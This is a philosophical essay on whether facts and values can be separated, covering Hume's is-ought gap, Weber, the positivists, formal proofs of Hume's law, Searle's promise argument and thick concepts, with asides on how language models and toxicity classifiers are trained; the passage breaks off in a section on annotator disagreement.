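# The fact/value divide in science and AI: can technical systems be neutral about what ought to be done?

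## What is the fact/value divide, and where did it come from?

The fact/value divide is the distinction many modern philosophers and scientists draw between claims about how the world is and claims about what ought to be done. "This drug lowers blood pressure" is a factual claim, while "this patient ought to take it" is a value claim. Researchers can test the factual claim by giving some people the drug and others a dummy pill, then comparing their blood pressure. Such a trial doesn't settle whether the patient ought to take the drug. She may be ninety and tired of taking pills. The drug may also make her dizzy, and she may mind the risk of a fall more than a slightly higher chance of a stroke.

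A *descriptive claim* is about how things are, were or will be. A *normative claim* is about what ought to be done, or what is good or bad. A descriptive claim can be false ("this drug cures baldness") or very uncertain. It can also be about people's normative opinions. For example, "Most cardiologists think this patient ought to take the drug" is descriptive, since a survey of cardiologists could refute it.

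Hardly anyone denies that facts and values differ, but people disagree about how deep the difference goes. In the encyclopedia article *Fact/Value Dichotomy*, Hugh Lacey contrasts a distinction with a dichotomy, meaning a gap that nothing can bridge. He dates the belief in a dichotomy to the beginning of the seventeenth century, and holds that philosophers thinking about science had paid little attention to the matter before then.

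### Purposes leave physics

Followers of Aristotle held that explaining a thing requires knowing, among other things, what it is for, which they called its final cause. The final cause of an eye is seeing, and that of an acorn is becoming an oak. On this view, a full description of a thing already contains a standard for judging it. Someone who knows what eyes are for can conclude that a blind eye is a bad one without any further premise about value.

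In the seventeenth century, several leading thinkers tried to do physics without appealing to purposes, or final causes. Francis Bacon compared the search for final causes to a virgin consecrated to God, who gives birth to nothing. Descartes thought such causes useless in physics because he considered it rash to suppose that he could discover God's aims. Spinoza called them human fictions. This left physics with matter moving under mathematical laws. The historian Alexandre Koyré, whom Lacey quotes, described the result as "the divorce of the world of value from the world of facts". Lacey gives the example of Newton's law of gravitation. No value judgment follows from it, and it makes no sense to ask whether one ought to obey it.

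This story is a little too simple. Pierre Gassendi and Robert Boyle, who both championed the new mechanical science, still explained some things by their purposes, as did Leibniz. *The Heyday of Teleology and Early Modern Philosophy* (McDonough, 2011) begins from the standard division between supporters and opponents of teleology (explanation by purposes), and its title suggests that McDonough is far from thinking the period simply ended it. The reasoning that people sometimes base on the story also has a gap. If physicists can do without purposes, it follows that their equations contain no values, but the equations don't settle whether anything is in fact good or bad.

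A second source of the divide, on Lacey's account, was the way scientists came to agree. People with different religions and politics can repeat a measurement and get the same number, but they do not seem to converge in the same way on how to live. So facts came to look objective and values subjective. This argument is weaker than it looks, since people also disagree about facts for long periods.

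### Hume on "is" and "ought"

The most famous statement of the divide is a single paragraph in *A Treatise of Human Nature* by the Scottish philosopher David Hume. It appears in the third book, which came out in late October 1740, though writers often date it to 1739, when the first two volumes appeared.

The paragraph closes a long argument that reason alone cannot discover right and wrong. Hume asks readers to examine a wilful murder and look for the fact in it that we call vice. They will find only passions, motives, intentions and thoughts, until they look inward and notice their own disapproval. He also compares a man who kills his parent with a sapling that outgrows and destroys the oak it sprang from. The relation is the same in both cases, since the offspring causes the parent's death, but nobody blames the sapling. Hume concludes that the wickedness cannot consist in the relation.

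Hume then observes that other writers begin by establishing that there is a God, or by remarking on human affairs, and that all their sentences have "is" or "is not" in them. Suddenly he meets "no proposition that is not connected with an ought, or an ought not". Hume says the new word expresses a new relation, and its users should explain how they could deduce it from entirely different premises. In the drug example, a doctor who argues "this pill lowers blood pressure, so you ought to take it" has made this step, probably without noticing.

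Philosophers still disagree about what Hume meant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, the dominant reading in the twentieth century was that he held that no normative conclusion follows logically from purely descriptive premises. The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare called that thesis "Hume's law", and the name has stuck, though Hume may not have held it. Philosophers have since tried both to prove the thesis and to refute it. Other readers think Hume meant that people cannot first acquire moral ideas by reasoning alone, and must feel approval or disapproval at some stage. On this reading, someone who already has moral ideas can still draw moral conclusions from facts about human feeling, as Hume himself often does.

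Hume thought morals could be studied scientifically, so he did not hold the modern view that science has nothing to do with them. The subtitle of the *Treatise* describes the book as an attempt to bring the experimental method into moral subjects. In it he explained moral judgment by sympathy, the process that passes one person's feelings on to another. We approve of kindness because we share, faintly, in the pleasure of those who receive it. From cases like this he drew the empirical generalization that every trait people count as a virtue is either agreeable or useful, to its owner or to others. Millican (2023), in *Hume's Ethics*, insists that Hume was "no moral sceptic or irrationalist", despite his notorious remarks about reason as the slave of the passions.

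Other Enlightenment writers went further. The French mathematician Condorcet told the Académie française in 1782 that the moral sciences should follow the same method as the physical sciences and could reach the same certainty, and he spent years applying probability theory to juries and elections. In England, Jeremy Bentham proposed judging laws by adding up the pleasures and pains they cause, counting such things as how intense each is, how long it lasts and how many people feel it. He opened his main book on the subject, published in 1789, by declaring that pain and pleasure determine what we shall do and also point out what we ought to do, joining description and prescription in a single claim. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* credits Hume with bringing the word "utility" into moral vocabulary and treats his theory as the immediate forerunner of Bentham's.

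Many people were trying to build a science of morals in the same period when facts and values were supposedly separated. Some of what they wanted is compatible with Hume's law, since a researcher can explain why people approve of kindness without assuming anything about whether they are right to. But Bentham also wanted to derive the correct law from facts about pleasure, and for that he needed the premise that lawmakers ought to aim at the greatest happiness.

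### Weber and the positivists

By the early twentieth century the question had moved from moral philosophy into the universities. In 1917 the German sociologist Max Weber gave a lecture to students in Munich. *Science as a Vocation, Philosophy as a Religion* (Hunter, 2018) describes the students as facing war and political conflict and wanting their professors to show them the way to a better future. Weber refused to give them this guidance. In the printed version of the lecture, *Science as a Vocation* (1919), he cites Tolstoy's complaint that science is meaningless because it doesn't answer the only important question, what we shall do and how we shall live. Weber thought it indisputable that science gives no such answer, but he wanted to know in what sense it gives none, and whether it might still be of use to someone who put the question properly.

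Weber's example was medicine. Doctors assume that they should preserve life and reduce suffering as far as possible. Medical research can show them how, but no amount of it can show whether a dying man who begs for release ought to go on living. In general, Weber says, we can learn from natural science what we must do *if* we wish to master life technically, but it leaves aside whether we should wish to. On these terms, "This patient ought to take the drug" becomes a scientific claim only when someone makes it conditional, as in "If she wants to lower her risk of a stroke and cares about little else, the drug is a good means."

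In his longer essay on the same theme, *The Meaning of Ethical Neutrality in Sociology and Economics* (1917), Weber demands only that researchers keep their findings separate from their own evaluation of those findings as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. He accepts that scientists value truth and choose topics they find important, and is impatient with those who raise this as an objection. He also thinks scientists may study other people's values as facts, and that they can help someone facing a practical choice by working out which means the person's goal requires, what side effects those means will have, and which of the person's other goals will suffer. He acknowledges that his rule is not itself scientific, since science cannot demonstrate what a teacher ought to do in a lecture room.

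Two of Weber's warnings recur in later disputes. One is that a speaker who "lets the facts speak for themselves" can push a political view harder than one who states it openly. The other is that a position halfway between two parties is no more scientific than either extreme, because it is also an evaluation. Hunter recounts that at a 1964 meeting in Heidelberg, the philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that Weber had turned values into objects of pure choice and reduced reason to the search for means. Hunter defends Weber, and points out that Weber saw the separation of facts and values as a product of history rather than a timeless truth about the intellect.

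The logical positivists, a movement of philosophers and scientists centred on Vienna in the 1920s and 1930s, went much further and held that a sentence has factual content only if some possible observation would count for or against it. Rudolf Carnap applied this test to ethics in *The Elimination of Metaphysics Through Logical Analysis of Language* (1932). If there are observable criteria for using the word "good", he argued, then "this is good" is a factual judgment and not a value judgment. If there are none, the sentence looks like a statement but has no factual content. Carnap concluded that no statement can express a value judgment.

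A. J. Ayer brought the view to English readers in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). He argued that someone who says "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only that you stole it. The word "wrongly" adds no fact and only expresses the speaker's feeling, as a tone of horror or exclamation marks would. Ayer accepted that this makes real disagreement about values impossible. He held that when people seem to argue about whether an act was wrong, they are arguing about its motives or effects, hoping that if they agree on the facts, they will feel the same way about the act. If that fails, he thought, they have no arguments left and resort to abuse.

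The positivists disagreed with each other more than this suggests. *Naturalistic Ethics* explains that Moritz Schlick, who led the Vienna group, considered ethics a science because he thought every meaningful ethical question has an answer. Carnap did not regard values as arbitrary either. According to *Carnap's Noncognitivism* (2024), he asked people to work out an attitude's consequences, and how it fits with their other attitudes, before settling on it. But he thought it logically possible for two people to share every belief, reason faultlessly, and want different things. Most philosophers have since given up the positivists' test of meaning, partly because it seems to fail its own standard, since it is neither a truth of logic nor something an observation could confirm.

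### Five claims that share a word

Hume, Weber and Ayer made different kinds of claim, though short histories present them as three steps towards one conclusion. On the usual reading, Hume's paragraph is about which conclusions follow from which premises. Weber set out how scholars should behave, and Ayer proposed a theory of what moral words mean. If Ayer is right, Hume's law follows, because moral sentences assert nothing and so cannot be the conclusion of a proof. But one can accept Hume's law and reject Ayer's theory entirely, holding that "cruelty is wrong" is plainly true but cannot be deduced from facts about nerves and pain.

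The word "neutral" obscures these differences and adds others. Lacey separates several theses within the slogan that science is value free: values should not decide which theories scientists accept, theories do not logically imply value judgments, and people of any outlook can use the results equally well. He also identifies a parallel set of theses about technology. Regrouped for this report, with political argument added, these theses become five claims.

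1. **The logical claim.** No normative conclusion follows logically from purely descriptive premises. The trial result alone does not entail that the patient ought to take the drug. Someone has to add a premise, for instance that she ought to do whatever most reduces her risk of a stroke.
2. **The linguistic claim.** Speakers can always separate what a sentence describes from what it evaluates. When a leaflet calls the drug "safe", a reader could in principle split the word into a rate of side effects and a judgment that the rate is acceptable.
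3. **The methodological claim.** Moral, social and political values should play no part in judging whether a scientific claim is supported. Philosophers call this the value-free ideal. The statistician who analyses the trial should not let the hope of a cheap treatment influence the verdict on whether it works.
4. **The technological claim.** Tools have no values of their own; only their makers and users do. This is the neutrality thesis. A pill in a bottle favours nobody's aims, and a nurse and a poisoner may put the same pill to different uses.
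5. **The political claim.** A person or an institution can be even-handed between people who disagree about policy or values. A public health agency might set out the case for and against paying for the drug from taxes, and take no side.

Evidence against one of these claims is often not evidence against another. If scientists do, and must, let moral considerations affect how much proof they demand, that would count against the methodological claim but not the logical one. The political claim is the easiest to confuse with the others, because even-handedness sounds like an absence of values even though it is closer to being a value itself. The agency has to decide which disagreements deserve two sides, and it presumably thinks it ought to treat citizens fairly.

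### How developers make a predictive model and a language model

People also use the word "model" in discussing artificial intelligence, where it can refer to several different things.

A hospital wants to estimate which patients will have a stroke in the next ten years. Its developers start with *data*, which here means past patients' ages, blood pressures and smoking habits, and whether each had a stroke in the following ten years. They choose a *training objective*, a formula that scores a set of predictions with a single number. A common choice is the average of a penalty, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to what actually happened. For a patient who had a stroke, the penalty is about 0.5 if the model had put the chance at 0.6, and about 2.3 if it had put the chance at 0.1. The developers then run a *learning algorithm*, a procedure that makes many small changes to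 the model's internal numbers (its parameters), each in a direction that lowers the average penalty. The result is a *trained model*, which takes a new patient's details and returns a probability of stroke, say 12%. The learning algorithm is distinct from the trained model, since the same algorithm run on weather records would produce a model that forecasts rain.

Developers start building a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, in much the same way. The data are vast quantities of text and computer code. The objective is to predict the next piece of text, usually a word or part of a word, from what came before, and the penalty can be the same formula. Training treats a page of a pharmacology textbook and a page of a sermon the same way. The resulting model can have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, and it produces text by repeatedly picking a likely next piece and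 adding it to the end. At this stage the model continues documents, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper.

Developers then turn the language model into an assistant through *preference training*. People compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one; in some versions, another model compares them using a list of written principles. A common method then trains a second model to score answers so that the differences in score match the recorded choices. Under the standard formula, an answer that scores one point higher than another is expected to win the comparison about 73% of the time. The learning algorithm then adjusts the language model towards answers with higher scores. Other methods skip the scoring model and adjust the language model directly from the comparisons. Developers also train the language model on tasks that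 a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that must pass a test.

Finally, a company adds *developer instructions*, ordinary text placed ahead of the user's message. The company might tell the model to answer briefly, or to send anyone with chest pain to a doctor. These instructions don't change the model's parameters, so two companies can run the same trained model with different instructions and give their customers noticeably different assistants.

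## Can an "ought" be derived from an "is"?

Hume's law is the claim that no normative conclusion follows logically from purely descriptive premises. It depends on a strict sense of "follows logically", in which the form of the argument must guarantee that the conclusion is true if the premises are, whatever the non-logical words mean. By this standard, even a trial result that gives a patient an excellent reason to take a drug doesn't entail that she ought to take it.

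The law that no "ought" follows from an "is" has two kinds of harmless exception. Contradictory premises entail everything, so "it is raining and it is not raining" entails that you ought to pay your rent. Any premise also entails every logical truth, such as "either you ought to pay your rent or it is not the case that you ought to". A careful statement of the law therefore requires consistent premises and a conclusion that isn't true by logic alone.

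The traditional argument for Hume's law is that the conclusion of a valid argument can't contain anything that isn't in its premises, though this principle has exceptions. Pigden (1989), in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, traces the principle back to the Stoics and thinks Hume relied on it. If it always held, any "ought" in a conclusion would have to come from the premises. Suppose someone argues that God commands her to give to the poor, so she ought to. Her argument becomes valid only if she adds that she ought to do whatever God commands, which is a moral principle.

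### Prior's dilemma

The New Zealand logician Arthur Prior defended Hume's law in a book of 1949 and changed sides in 1960. One of his examples begins with the sentence "Tea-drinking is common in England", which entails a longer one:

> Tea-drinking is common in England, or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

This longer sentence follows because an "or" sentence is true whenever one of its halves is. If the "or" sentence is normative, then a descriptive premise has entailed a normative conclusion, and Hume's law is false. If it isn't, we can combine it with another descriptive sentence, "Tea-drinking is not common in England." This rules out the first half of the "or" sentence, so the two premises together entail that all New Zealanders ought to be shot. That conclusion is clearly normative and neither premise is, so Hume's law is false in this case too.

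The law is about which conclusions follow from which premises, and both arguments are valid. So it doesn't help the law's defenders that the extra premise is untrue, or that nobody could accept the premises of both arguments at once.

Restall and Russell (2010), in *Barriers to Consequence*, proved a version of the law that applies only to purely descriptive and purely normative sentences. It counts the "or" sentence as a mixture that is neither. Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, objected that this version excludes too many sentences. In standard logic, "Every citizen ought to vote" means that each person either is not a citizen or ought to vote. It is therefore a mixture too, and their law leaves open whether facts alone could entail it.

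Another way out is to consider the premises together. In *Two Versions of Hume's Law*, Brown distinguishes requiring each premise to be nonmoral from requiring their conjunction to be nonmoral. Together, the premises of the shooting argument amount to "Tea-drinking is not common in England, and all New Zealanders ought to be shot", which nobody would call descriptive. Under the second requirement, one could therefore classify the "or" sentence as nonmoral without breaking the law. But "Every citizen ought to vote" would also have to be nonmoral, because "Nobody is a citizen" entails it.

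### Repair by replacement

Pigden's own repair starts from the suspicion that the shooting of New Zealanders is irrelevant to the argument. The premise that tea-drinking is common in England also entails "Tea-drinking is common in England, or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs", although it has nothing to do with hedgehogs. Another of Prior's examples has the same defect. If there is no man over twenty feet tall, it follows that there is no man over twenty feet tall who ought to sit in an ordinary chair, but also that there is none who is a hedgehog.

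Pigden calls a word *vacuous* in the conclusion of a valid argument if one can replace it throughout the conclusion with any other word of the same grammatical type without making the argument invalid. His version of Hume's law is that when "ought" appears in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in the premises, it is vacuous.

The proof is short and works for any non-logical word. Suppose "hedgehog" appears in a conclusion but not in the premises, and that replacing it with "hero" makes the argument invalid. Then there is a case in which the premises are true and the "hero" conclusion is false. If we let "hedgehog" mean in that case what "hero" means, the premises are still true, since "hedgehog" doesn't occur in them, but the "hedgehog" conclusion is false. So the original argument was also invalid.

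All this depends on treating "ought" as an ordinary word. Many logicians instead treat it as a logical word like "and" or "not", with its own rules, in systems called *deontic logics*. In most of them it is a logical truth that you never both ought to go and ought not to go. Like any logical truth, this follows from every premise, including one about tea. But its "ought" isn't vacuous, because replacing it with "possible" produces the false claim that it is never both possible that you go and possible that you don't. Pigden replies that deontic logic isn't really logic. Some moralities allow for tragic situations in which a person does wrong whatever she does, and he thinks it absurd to accuse their followers of a logical mistake.

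The Austrian philosopher Gerhard Schurz treats "ought" as a logical word. In *The Is-Ought Problem* (1997), he proved a similar result about whatever falls within its scope, meaning the part of the sentence that specifies what ought to happen. Pigden compares the two repairs in *On the Triviality of Hume's Law*. In Schurz's version, if premises without "ought" entail a conclusion containing it, one can keep the word but replace everything in its scope, and the conclusion still follows. The premise about tea entails that either tea-drinking is common or all New Zealanders ought to be shot, but it equally entails that either tea-drinking is common or they ought *not* to be shot, so an "ought" of this kind doesn't help anyone decide what to do.

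Schurz's proof covers a wide range of deontic logics, but not those with *bridge principles*, axioms that link what is or could be the case to what ought to be. In *Is, Ought, and Cut*, Gratzl and Pavlović (2023) proved for each of four deontic logics, ranging from very strong to very weak, that consistent, purely descriptive premises never yield a purely normative conclusion unless that conclusion is a logical truth. Their result does not cover mixed sentences, so it does not apply to Prior's example.

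### Russell's theorem

In *How to Prove Hume's Law* (2021), Gillian Russell sorts sentences by what can make them false rather than by the words they contain. She uses *possible worlds*, which are complete ways things could be. A *model* specifies a set of worlds *W*, which of them is actual, what is true in each, and which are ideal. The ideal worlds form a set *S*, which must have at least one member. "It ought to be that *p*" is true when *p* holds in every world in *S*.

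Russell counts a sentence as normative if, in at least one model, changing which worlds are ideal while holding everything else fixed can turn it from true to false. Otherwise it is descriptive. "Tea-drinking is common in England" is descriptive because its truth value doesn't depend on which worlds are ideal. "All New Zealanders ought to be shot" is normative because it is true if all New Zealanders are shot in every ideal world, but becomes false if we add an ideal world where one of them is not.

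Her theorem is that descriptive premises entail a normative conclusion only if, in every model where the premises are true, the conclusion is true under every choice of ideal worlds. To prove it, suppose this condition fails. Then in some model the premises are true, but changing which worlds are ideal makes the conclusion false. The premises are descriptive, so they remain true after the change. The changed model has true premises and a false conclusion, so the argument is invalid.

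Prior's "or" sentence about tea-drinking counts as normative, because in a model where tea-drinking is not common, its truth depends on whether New Zealanders ought to be shot. Prior has therefore drawn a normative conclusion from a descriptive premise. But his argument falls under the "unless" clause, because when tea-drinking is common, the sentence stays true however the ideals are changed. The argument concluding that all New Zealanders ought to be shot needs no exception, since the normative "or" sentence is one of its premises, and the premises taken together are also normative. "Every citizen ought to vote" also counts as normative, as Vranas wanted.

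The "unless" clause in a sense makes the theorem true by definition. When the premises are descriptive, the clause holds in exactly those cases where the argument is valid, so the theorem alone cannot show that a disputed derivation fails. The theorem is useful because it describes which normative conclusions facts can entail: those that no choice of ideals could make false, given those facts. So facts alone cannot entail a conclusion that is true on one person's ideals and false on another's, if both sets of ideals are possible given those facts.

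### Ability and necessity

Many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can". In 1964 George Mavrodes pointed out that this principle seems to break Hume's law, because it lets us infer a claim about duties from a claim about abilities. For example, if a patient is unable to swallow a pill, it follows that she has no duty to swallow it. One might reply that denying a duty isn't a normative claim, but Russell notes that similar reasoning yields "whatever is necessary is permitted", which contains no denial.

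Pigden denies that "ought implies can" is a truth of logic. Martin Luther held that people cannot act otherwise than they do, because God necessarily foreknows their actions, and that they nevertheless ought not to do some of what they do. Pigden doesn't find this view sensible, but he denies that it is self-contradictory. He thinks anyone who relies on "ought implies can" should state it as an extra premise, in which case the argument no longer starts from facts alone. Russell accepts the inference as valid and applies the "unless" clause. If there is no possible world in which the patient swallows the pill, there is no ideal world in which she does, whichever worlds one calls ideal.

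Vranas raised a related objection to Restall and Russell's earlier law, which had no "unless" clause. If something is necessary, it holds in every possible world, so it holds in every ideal one, and by the definition of "ought" it ought to be so. "Two plus two is necessarily four" thus entails "it ought to be that two plus two is four". Restall and Russell's formal language couldn't express this objection because it had no word for necessity, but Vranas thought they needed an answer for richer languages. Russell suggested to him in conversation that an ideal world might be an impossible one, which he found implausible. Russell's later theorem allows the inference, again under the "unless" clause.

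These are real exceptions to the slogan "no ought from an is", but they could not settle a practical dispute. Schurz showed that even with both principles added to the logic, facts entail that something ought to be so only where they also entail that it already *is* so.

### Searle's promise

The best-known attempt to derive a more useful "ought" is the one by Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*. It has five steps:

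1. Jones says to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
2. Jones has promised to pay Smith five dollars.
3. Jones has placed himself under an obligation to pay.
4. Jones is under an obligation to pay.
5. Jones ought to pay.

Searle fills the gaps with further premises. Some are empirical, such as that Jones speaks English and isn't acting in a play. He takes others to be true by definition, for example that promising is placing oneself under an obligation. Steps 4 and 5 also need the premise that other things are equal. He insists that none of these is a moral premise, and that the conclusion doesn't depend on what Jones wants.

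Thomson and Thomson (1969), in *How not to derive 'ought' from 'is'*, attacked the last two steps. They argued that if Jones needs the money to save a relative from destitution, other things are not equal, and deciding that takes a moral judgment. Searle had anticipated this objection. He says that often nobody has any reason against paying, so there is nothing to evaluate. He also says that one can move the condition into the conclusion, and "Other things being equal, Jones ought to pay" is still an "ought" statement. Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought*, agrees that this would be a genuine moral conclusion if Searle could reach it.

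Pigden thinks Searle can't derive an "ought" from an "is", for a reason he finds in Hare. Promising has rules, and the facts about Jones show only that he ought to pay *according to those rules*. Pigden compares this to a duel. The Earl of Winchelsea publicly accused the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, of plotting to bring in popery, and wouldn't apologise, so Wellington challenged him. According to the rules of duelling, Winchelsea now ought to fight or apologise. But someone can understand those rules and still think that nobody ought to fight duels. William Godwin, the eighteenth-century radical, understood what a promise was but held the eccentric view that promises create no obligation. He argued that if what you promised is just, you ought to do it anyway, and if it is unjust, you ought not to do it.

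Searle replied to such parallels that obligations require consent, and that Winchelsea had never agreed to be challenged. Pigden answers with the Greek legend of Orestes, who was obliged to avenge his father by killing his mother, and obliged not to kill her because she was his mother. He had consented to neither obligation. This seems right to me as a point about how people use the word "obligation", since most people think they owe their parents something without having agreed to it.

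Even a successful derivation would not refute Hume's law as a thesis about logic. "Fritz is a bachelor, so Fritz has no wife" is a good argument only because of what "bachelor" means, and one has to add the definition as a premise to make it logically valid. Searle's argument likewise relies on what "promise" and "obligation" mean. He is really challenging the stronger thesis that no definition links facts to values. Pigden thinks Hume rejected that thesis too, because Hume defined virtue as whatever quality gives a spectator a feeling of approval.

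### The "ought" of means and ends

Engineers routinely use "ought" on the basis of what seem to be facts alone, as in "If you want the bridge to stand, you ought to use steel." If tests show that every other available material would give way, this sentence may just mean that the bridge won't stand without steel. Read this way, it does follow from the tests, but it is a descriptive claim, like the conditional advice that Weber allowed scientists to give. Someone who wants the bridge to fall could accept the claim and still choose timber.

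Suppose instead that the engineer concludes, without any condition, "You ought to use steel". This is true if the builders use steel in every ideal world. The tests establish that they use steel in every possible world where the bridge stands, so the conclusion follows if the bridge stands in every ideal world. But if the ideals change so that nobody builds across the estuary in some of the best worlds, the test results stay the same and it is no longer true that the builders ought to use steel. Deontic logicians write this principle as □(*A* → *B*) → (O*A* → O*B*), which says that if *A* cannot happen without *B*, then if *A* ought to happen, so ought *B*. The goal is O*A*, and without it the facts about steel do not establish that the builders ought to use steel.

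"You want the bridge to stand" only describes a person, so it cannot be the missing premise. Deriving an "ought" from it requires a principle such as "people ought to do whatever gets them what they want", which would imply that someone who wants to poison a person ought to do so. A weaker principle, that people ought either to take the necessary means to their goals or to give the goals up, is easier to accept but still normative.

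The means-end principle can also lead to a wrong conclusion even when the "ought" it needs is among the premises. Gratzl and Pavlović discuss a puzzle in which Smith kills his mother. He ought not to, but if he does, he ought to do it gently. He can't kill her gently without killing her, so by the principle he ought to kill her. Some logicians take this as a reason to drop the rule behind the inference.

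### A gap in inference and a denial of moral facts

Pigden (2025), in his review of Russell's book *Barriers to Entailment*, argues that Hume's law has a better explanation than Ayer's view that moral sentences state no facts, because similar gaps appear outside morality. "Burgess and Maclean fled to Russia" does not entail "All the Cambridge spies fled to Russia". The first sentence stays true however many spies one adds to the model, but the second becomes false if one adds Blunt, who stayed in England. Russell proves this barrier in much the same way as Hume's law, except that she adds individuals instead of changing ideals. She also proves a barrier between the past and the future, and nobody infers from these gaps that general claims and predictions state no facts.

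The comparison is limited, because someone who can't deduce a general claim from particular cases can still collect more cases as evidence for it, and it is much less clear what would count as evidence for an "ought". But that is a separate problem from the one about deduction. Hume's law also doesn't show that moral facts would have to be of a special kind. Water is H₂O even though people couldn't deduce this from the meaning of "water", and goodness might likewise turn out to be some natural property. Pigden himself doesn't believe this. He thinks that moral judgments are attempts to state facts, but that claims such as "cruelty is wrong" are all false because there are no moral facts, though he doesn't base this view on Hume's law.

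## Can description and evaluation be separated in language?

Hume's law concerns arguments with purely descriptive premises, so applying it requires recognising purely descriptive sentences. "Tea-drinking is common in England" is one. "Caligula was cruel" is harder to classify, because historians can find evidence for or against it, but calling someone cruel normally also criticises them. If the sentence is descriptive, then "Caligula acted badly" appears to follow from a fact, and if it is normative, then history books contain many value judgments that look like facts.

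Philosophers call "cruel" a *thick* concept. Vayrynen (2016), in *Thick Ethical Concepts*, explains that applying such a concept somehow involves both evaluation and a good deal of description, whereas "good" and "right" are thin. If we hear that a firefighter did a good thing, we learn almost nothing about what she did, but if we hear that she did a brave thing, we learn that she faced some danger and that the speaker admires her for it. Thick words are the main evidence against the claim that speakers can always separate description from evaluation in language.

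### Putnam's argument

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam made the best-known case against separating description from evaluation. Putnam (2002), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, starts with the positivists' notion of a fact. In 1928 Carnap held that every factual statement could be translated into statements about experience. This standard excluded ethics, but it also threatened to exclude statements about electrons, which nobody can see. By 1938 Carnap let physicists use "electron" without defining it through observations, as long as their theory as a whole predicted experience better with the word than without it. This solved the problem for physics, but because the test now applied to whole theories, the positivists could no longer reject a single sentence such as "murder is wrong" on the grounds that no observation bears on it alone. The philosopher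 W. V. Quine described our inherited knowledge as a grey fabric, "black with fact and white with convention", and the economist Vivian Walsh added that, for all the positivists could tell, it might also be red with values.

This removes a reason for believing in the dichotomy, but it doesn't show that facts and values are entangled. In *On Entanglement of Fact and Value in the Views of Hilary Putnam*, Rosiak-Zięba (2018) also criticizes Putnam for using history selectively, because he relies on Quine but ignores a later essay in which Quine kept ethics apart from science.

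Putnam then argues that science depends on values of one kind. Physicists prefer simple and coherent theories, and to call a theory simple approvingly is to judge what one ought to believe. If value judgments only expressed feelings, so would these judgments about theories. Scientists can't independently justify their preference by citing how often simple theories have proved true, because they assess that record by the same standards. Putnam accepts that this reasoning is circular and that simplicity differs from moral values such as kindness. His argument therefore shows that some values can guide reasoning, but leaves open whether moral values can.

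People use the word "cruel" both to evaluate and to describe. If a parent asks about a child's teacher and is told "He is very cruel", the speaker doesn't need to add that he is not a good man. A historian can use the same word to explain why a regime's subjects rebelled. Carnap would have had to classify "cruel" as either an observation term like "blue" or a theoretical term like "charge", but it doesn't resemble either.

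Putnam keeps the *distinction* between facts and values, just as he thinks it is useful to distinguish chemical judgments from others. He rejects the *dichotomy*, which says that every judgment is either factual or evaluative, but not both, and that value judgments are beyond rational argument. "Robins have feathers" is a description and "murder is wrong" is a value judgment, but other sentences may be both.

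### Hare's reply, and what a neutral word would mean

Hare, who gave Hume's law its name, thought that one could split a thick word into a description and an attitude. He admitted that English has no neutral word for the descriptive half of "courageous", but said that "we could have such a word" and that meanwhile he would use "courageous" in a special tone of voice or in quotation marks. People do something like this when they say "It was brave of him, but I'm not recommending it."

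In *Objectivity and the Science/Ethics Distinction*, Putnam argues, following Iris Murdoch and John McDowell, that nobody can state the descriptive part of "cruel" without using "cruel" or a synonym. "Causing great suffering" fails because surgeons caused great suffering before there were anaesthetics without being cruel. "Causing needless suffering" is closer, but whether suffering is needless depends on what is worth suffering for. Putnam also thinks speakers can apply the word well to new cases, such as keeping a parrot alone in a cage, only if they understand the concerns behind it and can imaginatively identify with them. "Brave" works in the same way. A brave man and a foolhardy one may face the same danger with the same amount of fear, and we can tell them apart only by asking whether the goal was worth the risk.

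Millgram (1995), in *Thick Ethical Concepts and the Fact-Value Distinction*, also rejects the separation of fact and value, but thinks this argument against it has a gap. He turns Hare's suggestion into a general method of adding a star to any thick word, so that "courageous\*" applies to whatever "courageous" describes, without the praise. Although the starred word is defined by means of the original, people may be able to learn it without the evaluation. Programmers took "debugging" from "bug" in the sense of an insect, yet a beginner can learn to debug without thinking about insects. Putnam's side would have to show that nobody could master the starred word without sharing the evaluation.

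Millgram then asks whether the evaluative viewpoint affects which acts count as courageous. If it doesn't, it may only give people a motive to learn the word, just as only keen stamp collectors bother to learn the jargon of stamps. If it does, perhaps because people call fearless acts courageous only when they approve of them, then the word has a descriptive condition and an evaluative one, which we have just separated. He finds it unremarkable that nobody can define "courageous\*" in neutral terms, because most words, evaluative or not, can't be defined in other words. He also points out that we can distinguish facts from livers even though nobody without a liver could discern any facts.

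The weak point here is treating approval as a second, separate condition. If "needless" is removed from "needless suffering", what remains covers surgeons and dentists as well as torturers. Still, a speaker can use a viewpoint without holding it. The philosopher Bernard Williams, whom Millgram quotes, allowed that an insightful observer can anticipate how a community will use a concept without sharing its values, though the observer has to imagine them. Someone who sees no virtue in chastity can usually tell whom a Victorian would have called chaste. The argument from thick concepts therefore counts against the idea that neutral words can always replace loaded ones, but not against Hume's law, since a person can report that others would call Caligula cruel without saying that he acted badly.

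Putnam also appeals to politics, asking when a Nazi and an anti-Nazi ever agreed on the facts. Millgram has a more ordinary explanation for such disagreement: people with a large stake in a question deceive themselves. A better test would give several people with little at stake the same short text and ask them what is in it.

### Two annotators and one comment

AI developers often run something like this test. To build a model that flags abusive comments, they pay annotators to label thousands of comments as toxic or not, then train the model to predict the labels. Chatbot developers collect similar judgments about which answers are "helpful" or "harmful", which are also thick words. Annotators may disagree, for example, about whether telling a frightened patient her exact chance of a stroke is helpful or heartless.

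*ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) collects Reddit threads in six languages. One thread is about Ukrainians who joined the Pride parade in Warsaw while Poland was sheltering refugees from the war. A user asks why they think it is okay to protest "in a country that isnt theirs".

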